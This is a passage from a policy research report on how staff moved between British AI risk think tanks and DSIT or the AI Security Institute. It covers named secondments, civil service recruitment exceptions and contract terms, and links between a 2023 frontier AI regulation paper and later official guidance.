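Bill Anderson-Samways works for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an AI policy think tank separate from CLTR and GovAI. According to IAPS's *Bill Anderson-Samways*, he is a senior researcher there, spends most of his time on a contract with RAND, and is also on part-time secondment to AISI. The page is undated, but it places AISI in the Cabinet Office, which became correct only with the reorganisation of July 2026. He was therefore probably still on secondment in the second half of 2026,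 unless the page contains a mistake. It is also unclear from the page whether IAPS or RAND is lending him, so "on secondment from IAPS" may be too simple.

The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect society. It is not counted here as an AI risk think tank because extreme risk is not its main concern, but its researchers have skills that AISI needs. Andrew Strait is the most likely example of a move from Ada to AISI. *Andrew Strait*, his biography in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes him as an associate director at Ada who previously worked on ethics and policy at Google DeepMind. He appears to have joined AISI since then, but he is not in the table because the biography covers his time at Ada and doesn't give the date or terms of the move.

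According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, its senior researcher Elliot Jones was a GovAI summer fellow in 2022 and had worked at the think tank Demos. His Ada biography includes no government post. Like Jones, many GovAI fellows went to think tanks or already worked at them, and an AISI job was one of many possible outcomes.

The table lists the moves into government that a named organisation has confirmed, except those of the 2023 appointees Hogarth announced. Anderljung's move was outside the period and not into DSIT, but it is the only named move from GovAI.

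| Person | Came from | Government role | Dates | Form | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI | Senior AI policy specialist, Cabinet Office | 2022 | Secondment | Returned to GovAI, where he became director of policy and research |
| Shahar Avin | CSER, Cambridge | Joint lead of AISI's systemic safety grants | Announced May 2024; end date not given | Secondment | On CSER's staff list as assistant research professor |
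| Bill Anderson-Samways | IAPS and RAND | AISI; role not given | Undated, probably 2026 | Part-time secondment | None known; listed at IAPS and RAND |

All three moves are secondments, probably because of who publishes biographies. Think tanks keep secondees' pages online and have good reason to mention a prestigious secondment, while people who resign to join AISI usually leave no such record. The table therefore cannot show that secondment was the usual route. Unnamed GovAI fellows also took jobs at AISI, which is evidence that it was not the only route.

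### From government to non-profits

The same bias makes moves out of government easier to find, because non-profits publish staff biographies and tend to mention time in Whitehall. There are seven named examples, but only some involve AISI or DSIT.

| Person | Government role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Tommy Shaffer Shane | Led a DSIT team on AI and disinformation | Senior policy manager, CLTR |
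| John Lidiard | Senior adviser on digital technology; helped with AISI's misuse tests | Research Scholar, GovAI |
| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser, AISI | Senior research programme manager, Constellation Institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | Starting a non-profit for alignment research |
| Hamish Hobbs | Adviser to the Office for AI | Director of AI policy, CLTR |
| Oliver Ritchie | Adviser to ministers, HM Treasury | Research Scholar, GovAI |
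| Calvin Duff | Diplomat, Foreign Office | GovAI fellow, then senior fellow at IAPS |

Shaffer Shane's move from DSIT to CLTR is the closest to a direct reversal of the one that critics of the hiring have in mind. According to *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, a biography from the American security think tank CNAS, he led a DSIT team that ran a £10 million programme to develop AI techniques for analysing disinformation. He also assessed the risk that frontier AI would damage people's ability to tell what is true, and worked on policy responses. At CLTR, he led the AI policy unit's work on extreme risks. CLTR's 2024 assessment of AI and disinformation covered a subject he knew from DSIT, though it is unclear whether he worked on it.

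Lidiard also moved from government to GovAI. He was a senior policy adviser on digital technology and, according to GovAI's *John Lidiard*, supported AISI's misuse evaluations, which test whether people could use a model to cause harm. He may have done this as an AISI employee or from another part of government. GovAI listed him among its new Research Scholars for 2025, and he now studies UK AI policy.

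GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes Wallich as a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI who now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that focuses on AI safety. He develops programmes there and mentors safety researchers in Britain and the United States. His AISI title suggests policy work, which would make him one of the few AISI policy staff identified in the public record. The article does not cover what he did before AISI or suggest that he came from a think tank.

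Irving worked on the technical side of AISI, which he joined from Google DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and that he would start a non-profit there to research alignment (how to make AI systems behave as people intend). He called AISI his favourite job to date. His departure is significant for AISI but has no bearing on how policy staff moved.

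Hobbs took the longest route, ending as CLTR's director of AI policy. Longview's *Hamish Hobbs*, written while he worked for the philanthropic adviser, lists his work advising the Australian Prime Minister's department and the Office for AI, the unit that handled AI policy before DSIT took it over. He was also a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he joined Longview, which placed him at the OECD. He moved to CLTR after that. His route is roughly the reverse of Leung's indirect move into government. His appointment gave CLTR someone with first-hand experience of how the government makes AI policy, although he did not join from DSIT.

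Ritchie and Duff came from departments with no special role in AI safety. At the Treasury, Ritchie advised ministers on subjects including tax reform and the COVID-19 response. Duff spent a decade in the Foreign Office, including a posting in Hong Kong, then did a GovAI winter fellowship on how Chinese commentators discuss Western essays about advanced AI, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Think tanks have evidently hired generalist officials for their knowledge of government, and people like Duff have used the fellowships to change career, so a GovAI fellowship can lead out of the civil service as well as into it.

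Companies compete for the same people. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had joined DSIT from his PhD, spoke at an event at GovAI's London office in November 2025 as a member of Anthropic's international policy staff. A count of only the moves between government and non-profits would leave him out.

Former officials who join think tanks often write about the policies of the government they left. In 2025, Ritchie, a former Treasury official, and Anderljung, a former secondee to the Cabinet Office, worked with a third author on a GovAI report that traced the history of British AI policy and proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI. GovAI published it as outside research, and DSIT officials who read it would have been getting advice partly from people who had worked in government.

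## Secondments, fixed-term posts and permanent jobs under civil service rules

People who join DSIT from think tanks, like other outside recruits, either win an advertised competition or come in under an exception to the usual recruitment rules. The route affects how long they can stay and who must approve the appointment. Mid-level policy staff can join by either route without their names being published. This is one reason the government named none of the people in the DSIT secondments and AISI jobs that GovAI reported.

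### Fair and open competition

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets and enforces the rule. Under its *Recruitment Principles 2018*, merit means choosing the best available person against published criteria, and fairness means assessing candidates without bias. In an open competition, the department advertises the job publicly and anyone can apply.

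A panel of at least two people ranks the suitable candidates and must offer the job to whoever comes first. Panel members must declare any conflict of interest, including whether they already know an applicant. AI governance is a small field, so an official interviewing someone from GovAI may well have a conflict to declare. The panel may not treat candidates better or worse because of their affiliations. A minister can meet the shortlisted candidates and pass on views about them, but cannot sit on the panel or add anyone to the shortlist. Special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, cannot take any part in the process.

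Most civil servants join through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 56,194 people recruited this way in the year to March 2025, and 4,498 recruited by exception, about 7 per cent of the total.

Departments can fill fixed-term as well as permanent jobs by competition, so a short contract does not prove that a department skipped the competition. For example, a GovAI fellow who answered an AISI advert, came top and signed a two-year contract would hold a temporary post but would not have been appointed by exception.

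### Exceptions and the two-year limit

Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from competition where the needs of the civil service justify it, or where the government is running an employment scheme for a particular group. Four of the ten exceptions could apply to someone from a think tank.

| Exception | When a department can use it | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Temporary appointment | The need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition | Two years |
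| 3: Secondment | An outside organisation lends a member of its staff | Two years |
| 4: Highly specialist skills | The civil service lacks the skills, and a competition probably would not find someone in time | Two years |
| 5: Former civil servant | The person originally won a competition, left within the past five years and returns at the same pay band or lower | None; the job can be permanent |

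Exception 1 gives departments the most freedom. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) notes that the appointee does not need unique or specialised skills, because the test is whether the job is urgent or short. DSIT could use Exception 1 to hire a capable policy adviser from CLTR for a year without arguing, as Exception 4 would require, that nobody in Whitehall could do the work. Only five of the 461 exception requests the Commission considered in 2024–25 relied on Exception 4.

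Exception 5 could help people who move back and forth between government and think tanks. An official who won a DSIT job in open competition and left for CLTR in 2024 would have until 2029 to return to a permanent post at their old grade without competing again. There is no sign that any of the former officials now at CLTR or GovAI has done so.

Temporary appointments and secondments normally last no more than two years. Departments can make temporary appointees permanent without a new competition only at the two most junior grades, so policy advisers do not qualify. An adviser who wants to stay has to win an advertised job, or the department has to get the Commission's approval for an extension.

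Departments have to justify keeping someone past the two-year limit, but the Commission usually agrees. In 2024–25, 233 of the requests it considered, about half the total, were to keep people below director level beyond two years or beyond a term it had already approved. It approved 216 as submitted, approved 13 in part and refused four.

### When the Commission has to approve

Departments can approve most exceptions themselves. They need the Commission's permission in advance in four cases:

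- the job is at Senior Civil Service Pay Band 2 (usually a director's grade) or above, or the salary reaches that band's minimum at any grade
- the department wants to extend or change a fixed-term appointment that the Commission approved at that level
- the same person had another exception appointment in the previous 12 months
- the appointment would last more than two years in total

Many technical specialists well below director rank earn enough to meet the salary test. The threshold was £88,000 in March 2018 and had risen to £97,000 by the time Kate Owen, then the Commission's interim chief executive, explained the system in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. She gave AI as an example of a field where the civil service struggles to recruit. For secondees, the test counts their full salary, even if their home employer pays all of it.

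Every month since October 2024, the Commission has published a list of the exceptions it approved at or above the Pay Band 2 minimum, with each person's name, department, job title and length of appointment. Before that, it published the list once a year. For everyone else, it publishes only totals.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 28 people for October 2025, eight of them at DSIT. All eight were secondees, including an "AI for Science Expert Adviser" and an "AI and Robotics Advisor", and none had a job title that mentioned AISI or frontier AI. The Commission does not publish previous employers, so finding a think tank recruit in these lists means checking each name against biographies.

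Of the 461 requests in 2024–25, the Commission approved 421 as submitted and 32 in part, and refused eight. It refused none of the 126 requests for new appointments at director-level pay. This could mean that departments submit only strong cases or that the bar is low. Demand has since levelled off. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reported 442 cases between January and November 2025, compared with 453 in the same months of 2024.

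### The letter of August 2024

On 30 August 2024 Gisela Stuart, the First Civil Service Commissioner, wrote to the heads of all the departments the Commission regulates to announce a short review of the exceptions that departments had approved themselves since 1 July (Stuart, 2024). She cited "interest in a number of recent Civil Service appointments" and the importance of public trust, and did not mention AISI. The concern was probably about people with Labour connections, since Labour had taken office eight weeks earlier and the review later noted that having worked for a political party or donated to one does not bar anyone from the civil service.

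The review is still useful for think tank hires because it covered the level at which most policy advisers work. In July and August 2024, 70 departments and other bodies made 550 such appointments, about half the previous year's rate. The Civil Service Commission was largely satisfied and found only two breaches, both minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office. But some departments used the full two years without explaining why they could not run a competition sooner, and a few did not explain why they chose a particular person.

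The Commission told departments to record how they found each person, why they could not hold a competition, who would do the job afterwards and whether there was a conflict of interest. These questions make sense for think tank hires, because officials who already take advice from CLTR or GovAI could easily appoint someone they know without looking further. When Stuart asked for an update in December 2025, about half of the organisations had fully adopted the recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*.

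The Commission also audits departments. In 2024–25 it rated DSIT "fair", the second of four grades, and the Cabinet Office, which is now due to take over AISI, "needs improvement", the third. A full audit samples six recruitment campaigns and six exceptions from the whole department, so neither rating is strong evidence of how AISI hires.

### AISI's class approvals

AISI wanted to make many exception appointments quickly, at salaries that needed the Civil Service Commission's approval. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (January 2026) describes what the two organisations worked out.

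AISI approached the Commission in 2024. It was competing with companies for people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT argued that it had to set up the team quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the jobs needed specialised AI and technical skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

The Commission responded by piloting class approvals, which give a department permission, before it has chosen the individuals, to make a set number of exceptions of a defined type. AISI could then hire without sending the Commission a separate case each time, but it had to keep to the agreed types of role, put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and report regularly on the people it appointed. The Commission was satisfied with the results and expanded the pilot, increasing DSIT's allowance of exceptions. It has since offered the same arrangement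 to other organisations. In 2024–25 it issued ten class approvals, including one for Australians on secondment to Britain's nuclear submarine programme.

Owen said in January 2026 that the Commission had helped AISI "not by lowering standards" but by applying the rules flexibly. Jade Leung, speaking for AISI, said the arrangement had allowed it to compete for sought-after technical staff. Owen and Leung had both helped to create the scheme, and the Commission did not give the size of the allowance or say whether it had ever objected to a hire. The Commission's account is good evidence that it knew what AISI was doing and approved, but it is not independent evidence that AISI found better people this way than it would have through open competition.

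DSIT's case also rested on technical skills, and would be harder to make for policy staff because the civil service already employs thousands of people who can draft a briefing or negotiate a text. Specialist knowledge of frontier AI might have justified an exception in 2024, but policy advisers from think tanks would seldom have cost more than £97,000, so DSIT could have approved their appointments without the Commission.

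### Contract terms in 2024 and 2025

Around the time of the pilot, AISI published two adverts for engineers to work on its testing platform, both of which closed on 28 August 2024. Both offered a salary of £85,000 to £115,000 and a term of 12 to 24 months, and neither offered a permanent post. Both listed "temporary (not fair and open)", loan and secondment as contract types, and one also listed fixed term. Loans were for existing civil servants.

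AISI's hiring was better than the phrase "not fair and open" suggests. It advertised the jobs publicly, and candidates could face up to six stages, including a coding test and a take-home exercise. It assessed people as they applied, probably to make offers quickly instead of waiting to compare all the candidates.

The salary range ran from below the Commission's threshold to above it. If the threshold was £97,000 by then and allowances counted towards it, DSIT could have approved an engineer on £90,000 itself, but would have needed the Commission's permission for a colleague on £105,000 in the same job. Only the higher-paid engineer's name could later appear on a public list.

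AISI also told applicants who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules that it might be able to bring them in on secondment from their current employer or from "a third party organisation". Someone who joined through a third party could therefore have a biography listing an employer they had barely worked for.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom AISI appointed, with dates from April to October 2025. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments under Exception 1. The list also includes 18 secondees elsewhere in government, 12 of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator.

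The list covers only well-paid people hired under class or bulk approvals, so it doesn't show whether AISI stopped using secondments in 2025. GovAI, for example, could have lent AISI someone on a modest salary without the Commission hearing about it. The list does show that AISI was giving its highly paid recruits the longest term available without a special extension, at a time when the Commission was criticising other departments for using the full two years without good reason. AISI may have had better reasons, since few engineers would leave a technology company for a six-month contract.

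Most of the 15 job titles are technical, such as research engineer, head of alignment and chief information security officer. A "technical engagement lead" may have done some policy work, but none of the titles contains the word "policy".

One of the 15 is Shahar Avin, the CSER researcher seconded to AISI in 2024. The Commission's entry for him, dated 4 July 2025, gives his job as "Societal Resilience Data Scientist". AISI had appointed him directly for two years, although his place on a Cambridge staff list suggested that he had gone back to the university. He is the only named person so far to move from one of the AI risk centres into a government job rather than a loan. Because his new post followed the secondment so closely, it would probably have needed the Commission's approval even on a lower salary.

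### The DSIT Fellowship

DSIT also runs its own secondment scheme. In its 2026/27 brochure, it offered experts a 12-month part-time secondment to one of its policy teams from autumn 2026. One of the eight AI placements was for a "Frontier AI Fellow". DSIT reimburses the home employer for the fellow's time, up to the equivalent civil service pay band.

The eligibility rules would exclude most think tank staff. Applicants must be mid- to late-career, on an employer's payroll and affiliated with one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society, the British Academy or the trade association techUK. A senior researcher at CLTR who held a British Academy award could apply, but a typical GovAI Research Scholar could not. GovAI therefore probably arranged its secondments directly with DSIT.

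One earlier fellow, Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth, did end up at AISI. She first joined the Central AI Risk Function, one of DSIT's AI policy teams, as a part-time risk analyst, and wrote in the brochure that she later moved to AISI in an internal restructuring. Across the two teams, she worked on ways of measuring harm from AI and assessed other countries' laws, so she counts as policy staff. Her university had no particular link to the AI risk think tanks. Her move suggests that AISI gained some of its policy staff through reorganisation rather than recruitment.

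### An 18-month secondment, step by step

Suppose an analyst at a London think tank earns £60,000 and DSIT wants her for 18 months to work on frontier AI regulation. She has never worked in government.

The DSIT team writes a business case explaining why it needs her, how it found her and why it is not running a competition. If the team follows the Commission's advice, the case also covers conflicts of interest and what happens when she leaves. In most departments, someone independent of the team, usually in human resources, approves the case, often with a senior civil servant. The Commission does not need to approve the secondment, because her salary is below the threshold, the secondment is shorter than two years and it is her first. The Commission would see the paperwork only if her case were in an audit sample.

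The think tank keeps paying her and negotiates with DSIT how much of the cost DSIT will refund. If DSIT refunds £55,000 a year, the think tank pays the remaining £7,500 over the 18 months and has to manage without her. If the think tank relies on grants, as CLTR and GovAI do, a grant-maker could indirectly be paying a small part of the cost of a policy adviser in Whitehall.

While she is at DSIT, she must follow the Civil Service Code's standards of integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, as permanent staff do. If her team considers a proposal from her own think tank, she has to deal with it objectively. DSIT is responsible for her background checks and for handling any conflict of interest. A colleague who thought she was breaking the Code could complain to DSIT and then, if still dissatisfied, to the Commission.

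No public list would have to include her name. She would be counted among several thousand people in the annual total of exceptions, and also in DSIT's count of staff on loan if she was there on 31 March. Small changes to the example would alter who decides, but she would be named only if her salary were much higher.

| Change to the example | Who approves | Does the Commission publish her name? |
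|---|---|---|
| No change | DSIT | No |
| Her salary is £105,000 | The Commission | Yes |
| DSIT extends the secondment to 30 months | The Commission | No |
| DSIT gives her a temporary job three months after she leaves | The Commission | No |
| She wins an open competition for a permanent job | DSIT's selection panel | No |

### Temporary and permanent staff at DSIT

Most staff across DSIT as a whole are recorded as permanent. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 gave the average size of the core department as 3,831 full-time equivalents, of whom 3,578 (93 per cent) were "permanent employed staff", 242 were "others", and the rest were ministers and special advisers. A year earlier, there were 2,829 permanent staff and 137 others, according to DSIT's *Accountability report* (2025).

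DSIT probably counts most of its fixed-term employees, including AISI's, as permanent in these figures. The core department had 119 highly paid contractors in March 2025 and 253 in March 2026, an average of about 186. It also had an average of about 52 people on loan who were not on its payroll. Together they come to about 238, almost exactly the number of "others". The comparison is rough because it mixes headcounts with full-time equivalents, but it suggests that the "others" include hardly anyone on a two-year contract. Many of AISI's technical staff are apparently on such contracts, so the 93 per cent figure is not good evidence that AISI's recruits have permanent jobs.

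On 31 March 2026, DSIT's core department was hosting 186 people on loan from other organisations, including other parts of government. Of these, 128 were on DSIT's payroll and 58 were not. Outside secondees are most likely to be among the 58, since their home employers go on paying them. If GovAI had five people at DSIT on that date, they would have made up less than a tenth of that group. The 58 included 35 people at the two middle grades, Senior Executive Officer and Grade 7, where the Commission would rarely publish a name. DSIT holds no central data on how long loans are likely to last, so its accounts don't show how many are short placements and how many run close to the limit.

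Temporary terms were probably the norm for people who came from AI risk think tanks. GovAI and CSER both reported secondments, AISI's 2024 adverts offered no permanent posts, and every AISI recruit on the 2025 list had a two-year appointment. No one is known to have gone straight from CLTR or GovAI into a permanent job at AISI or DSIT. The evidence is skewed, though, because the Commission names well-paid people appointed by exception, but there is no public record of who wins ordinary policy jobs in open competition. The GovAI fellows who took "full-time" jobs at AISI could have been hired that way.

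It is also unclear how many people stayed on after their first contract. Anyone who joined on a two-year exception in the summer of 2024 would have reached the limit in the summer of 2026, as the government was moving AISI to the Cabinet Office. The 15 people on the 2025 list will reach it between the spring and autumn of 2027. AISI will then have to ask the Commission for extensions, hold competitions for permanent jobs, or let them go. At this level of pay, the Commission would publish any extensions by name.

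## Skills and contacts shown in job adverts, joint papers and personal accounts

Think tank analysts have most of the skills AISI listed in an advert for a junior policy post, but few have the Whitehall experience it wanted for a more senior one. Their contacts are easier to trace. Three of the 24 people who co-wrote a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI later worked for the Frontier AI Taskforce or AISI, and several proposals from the same circle resemble official guidance published that autumn. This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because companies, officials and other research groups were making very similar proposals.

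### What AISI wanted from policy staff

Two adverts, both undated but written after the AI Security Institute (AISI) took that name in February 2025, show how much the requirements vary. AISI's advert for a *Strategy Lead* sought "a seasoned Whitehall operator" on £54,415 to £64,995. The postholder would lead advice to ministers on AI security, brief them for Parliament, and sort out policy problems holding up AISI's research. Reform of the Computer Misuse Act was a recent example. Applicants had to have advised ministers or senior officials directly, know Whitehall very well, and have worked across government. A background in AI policy was desirable but not required, as was experience in a private office, the small team of officials that supports a minister.

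The AI Security Institute's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, paid £40,415 to £48,620, would help ministers and officials prepare for AI powerful enough to change how the whole of government works. AISI wanted people who understood how advanced AI systems are built and how they could threaten national security, and who could turn technical material into clear briefs and slides. Experience in government, policy or the AI field was desirable but not essential. A good GovAI fellow could have made a strong application for this job, but would probably have been rejected at the first sift for the strategy job.

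The table compares these criteria with the work that CLTR and GovAI staff do.

| What AISI asked for | Similar work at a think tank | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanations of technical subjects | Policy briefs and memos | Well |
| Knowledge of how advanced AI could cause serious harm | Risk frameworks, evidence to Parliament | Well, though analysts may know less about how companies build the systems |
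| Good relationships across organisations | Workshops, interviews with officials | Fairly well |
| Direct advice to ministers or senior officials | Round tables, comments on draft policy | Partly |
| Deep knowledge of Whitehall | Little, except for former officials and secondees | Poorly |
| Private office or Cabinet Secretariat experience | None | Has to come from a government job |

Even skills that carry over need adapting. Candidates for the strategy post had to write a ministerial briefing of no more than two pages on a topical AI issue. AISI encouraged them to use AI and then asked which model and prompts they had used. CLTR's 2023 briefing with the Alan Turing Institute, by contrast, runs to more than 45 pages and sets out several policy options for each stage of an AI system's life. A think tank can leave the government to choose among such options, but an official has to tell the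 minister which one to take, which departments will object and how Parliament will react, and then carry out the decision even if the minister chooses something else.

Some think tank staff already know how Whitehall works. CLTR's Tommy Shaffer Shane led a team at DSIT, and Oliver Ritchie of GovAI advised Treasury ministers. A secondment also helps, since six months in a DSIT policy team would give a GovAI researcher experience to cite in the part of the application about Whitehall processes. One CLTR analyst could therefore meet the requirements of a strategy advert when a colleague does not.

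The strategy team had nine people when AISI placed the advert. This is the only published figure for any part of AISI's policy staff. AISI said the team's members came from the civil service, the tech sector and strategy consulting. It did not mention think tanks there or in the recruiting pitch on its "About" page. AISI did not present either list as complete, but one person from CLTR would make up 11 per cent of a team of nine, and AISI might have been expected to mention policy research if several members had come from it.

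DSIT has treated outside contacts as a qualification in their own right. For one fellowship placement, it wanted an AI expert who would "improve our connectivity to the external AI ecosystem" as well as give advice. On its *Careers* page, the AI Security Institute lists "bridge-builders", who like working with companies, non-profits and governments, among the people who do well there. CLTR and GovAI staff spend much of their time on this kind of work.

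GovAI also gives its trainees some of this experience. Its fellowship has an applied track for projects other than research, and GovAI says that both AISI and CLTR submitted projects for it in summer 2026. Fellows on this track have written memos for policies still being developed and designed training for policymakers. A fellow on an AISI project would not be an AISI employee and might not be a secondee, but AISI could see the quality of their work before they applied for a job.

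Nationality and residence rules also make policy jobs harder for think tank staff to get than technical ones. AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Both policy posts also required a security check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. An American researcher who had moved to London a year earlier to work at GovAI could probably have applied to AISI as an engineer but not as a policy adviser.

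The interviews can also favour insiders. AISI promises on its *Careers* page that applicants need not answer in rigid civil service formats such as STAR (situation, task, action, result), yet the strategy advert told candidates to prepare their examples in that format. AISI seems more open in its *Strategy Associate* advert, where it wrote that its staff came from "all walks of life".

### The network behind one 2023 paper

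Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the most capable models needed their own rules because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, companies would struggle to stop misuse of a released model, and such models could spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, requirements for developers to register with and report to regulators, and ways of enforcing compliance, possibly including licences.

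"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" appeared in July 2023, a month after Ian Hogarth took over the Taskforce. Four of its 24 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation, and Jess Whittlestone gave CLTR. Others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and law firms.

Divya Siddarth and Jade Leung were working for the Taskforce within about three months of the paper's publication, and Shahar Avin went to AISI in 2024. Markus Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office before the paper came out. He advised there on Britain's approach to regulating AI, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*.

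Three authors, an eighth of the total, went on to the Taskforce or AISI. They had been working for a company, a technology governance non-profit and a university. None of the five authors from GovAI and CLTR is known to have made the same move.

Co-authorship can also be weak evidence of skills or contacts. Anderljung and colleagues said that contributions ranged from writing to giving detailed feedback or joining a workshop on a draft, and that authors did not necessarily agree with everything in the paper. They credited Leung with helping to write it, bring people together and set its direction, and gave Whittlestone similar credit for editing and convening. These two must have worked together fairly closely. Avin and Siddarth were among the other 18 authors, whose individual contributions are not public, and either may have only commented on a draft.

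The paper also stands out because some of its authors later joined the government, and choosing it for that reason makes the network look more closely connected than it was. A fairer test would take every large 2023 paper on AI regulation and count the authors who became officials. The field was so small that many of those papers would probably have included one or two.

But other ties support the general picture. Whittlestone and Avin also worked together on the CLTR and Turing Institute briefing that August, and Robert Trager, another of the 24, commented on it. When Avin went to AISI to lead its grants programme, one of the partners was the Turing Institute, where he already knew people. As the national institute for AI, it would probably have been a partner whoever ran the programme, but his contacts must have made it easier to get started.

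GovAI, Leung's old organisation, still listed her as an affiliate while she was the Prime Minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. The title may involve regular work or almost none, so it suggests that Leung and GovAI's researchers could easily reach each other, but it is weaker evidence that they discussed any particular policy.

### Proposals that resemble official guidance

In June 2023, before the paper on frontier regulation came out, Mulani and Whittlestone published *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* on GovAI's blog, suggesting a pilot scheme in which AI companies would voluntarily send the government reports on their largest models before, during and after training. The reports would cover safety test results and the amount, type and location of the computing power used. A policy manager and two experts would analyse them and advise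 the rest of government. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested finding the experts through a secondment scheme, such as DSIT's Expert Exchange, and wrote that GovAI would be willing to provide secondees or help arrange them. GovAI lent staff to DSIT that year, but there is no evidence that those staff worked on this idea.

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), the briefing from CLTR and the Turing Institute, built on the scheme and cited the blog post. It sorted risks into those that arise while a model is being designed and trained, when people start to use it, and as it spreads through society. It recommended sharing information with regulators, collecting reports of AI incidents and marking AI-generated content. It also recommended that the government explore licensing, registration and legal liability.

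The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. The paper sets out nine kinds of safety practice that companies might adopt. The table shows which of the proposals reappeared.

| Proposal | Who made it in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to government before, during and after training | Mulani and Whittlestone; Janjeva and colleagues (in outline) | Official guidance in October 2023, voluntary |
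| Details of where a model's computing power is and who provides it | Mulani and Whittlestone | Official guidance, voluntary |
| Outside experts examine models | Anderljung and colleagues | Official guidance, voluntary; AISI also tests models |
| Risk assessments decide whether and how to release a model | Anderljung and colleagues | Official guidance, voluntary |
| Markers to identify AI-generated content | Janjeva and colleagues | Official guidance, voluntary |
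| Licensing or registration of developers | Anderljung and colleagues; Janjeva and colleagues | Government still working on a bill in December 2024 |

The closest match is on computing power. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies to report how much they used, where it was and who provided it. The guidance suggests telling the government the location and provider too, along with the maximum amount a company plans to use. That passage leaves out the number and type of chips, but adds items that Mulani and Whittlestone had not included, such as a justification of why the training run would not pose an unacceptable risk.

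These documents alone don't show that the think tanks wrote government policy, because the same ideas could have reached the guidance in at least four other ways.

On computing power, the think tank researchers Mulani and Whittlestone were developing an idea that the government had already published. They quoted a passage from its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation that suggested monitoring computing power and raised the possibility of compulsory reporting.

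They had also interviewed officials for the post, including staff at the Office for AI, the Foreign Office and the competition regulator. If an official told them in May that the government needed to know about new models earlier, and they recommended this in June, its appearance in guidance in October would reflect a view the official already held.

Companies are another likely source. According to the guidance, many leading companies had committed in July 2023 to six practices, including information sharing, outside testing and markers for AI-generated content. The officials who wrote the guidance would have had to include these even if GovAI had published nothing.

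Other researchers wanted similar things. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK*, written when the Taskforce was still called the Foundation Model Taskforce, said that AI models were too often "black boxes" to the government and called for more transparency and monitoring. Officials said they had drawn on research institutes, universities, companies and civil society in general.

The term "frontier AI" raises the same problem. Anderljung and colleagues defined it as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The government defined it as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, with no mention of danger. By September 2023 the government had replaced "Foundation Model" with "Frontier AI" in the Taskforce's name. The timing suggests that officials had read the paper or talked to its authors,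 but leading AI companies had set up a Frontier Model Forum in July, so the term was already in use elsewhere.

If the think tanks influenced the guidance, they probably did so from outside government. Leung joined the Taskforce only in the month the guidance came out, and Siddarth was working on tests of AI's social effects. Avin arrived the following year. Whittlestone, who contributed to all three documents, is not known to have had a government job or secondment.

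Career officials also played a large part in this policy. Gabi Commatteo wrote key sections of the March 2023 white paper, ran a consultation with more than 400 organisations and individuals, and helped develop policy for the Bletchley summit, according to Imperial College London's *2026 fellows*. She has held posts at DSIT, its predecessor for digital policy, AISI and the medicines regulator. She is therefore one of the few identifiable people to have done policy work at AISI, and she came from inside government.

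Licensing is the best test of whether hiring think tank staff turned their proposals into law, because the think tanks and their co-authors proposed it and most of the industry's voluntary commitments did not require it. The October guidance set out no obligations. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) wrote in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, 17 months after the paper on frontier regulation, that the government was still developing a bill. By then Leung had been at the Taskforce or AISI for more than a year and Avin for several months. Hiring people who had worked on the proposal evidently did not get it into law quickly, although Anderljung and colleagues had presented licensing only as an option and had warned against overregulation.

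A draft showing that an official copied a passage, or a statement by someone who was present, would be much better evidence of influence. The one statement of that kind comes from a technical recruit, Geoffrey Irving, who wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that colleagues asked him in his first few days at the institute in 2024 to help get the technical details right in the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul summit.

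### Why people joined, and what frustrated them

No one who moved directly from CLTR or GovAI to the Taskforce or AISI seems to have published an account of the move. The people who have talked about their moves came from companies and universities, or do not say where they worked before.

Leung is the nearest to a think tank recruit. According to TIME's profile of her, she took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI, and she said decisions about how to govern AI should belong to "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people", outside the companies that build it. Two and a half years later, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said she was kept awake at night by how fast the technology was moving compared with governments.

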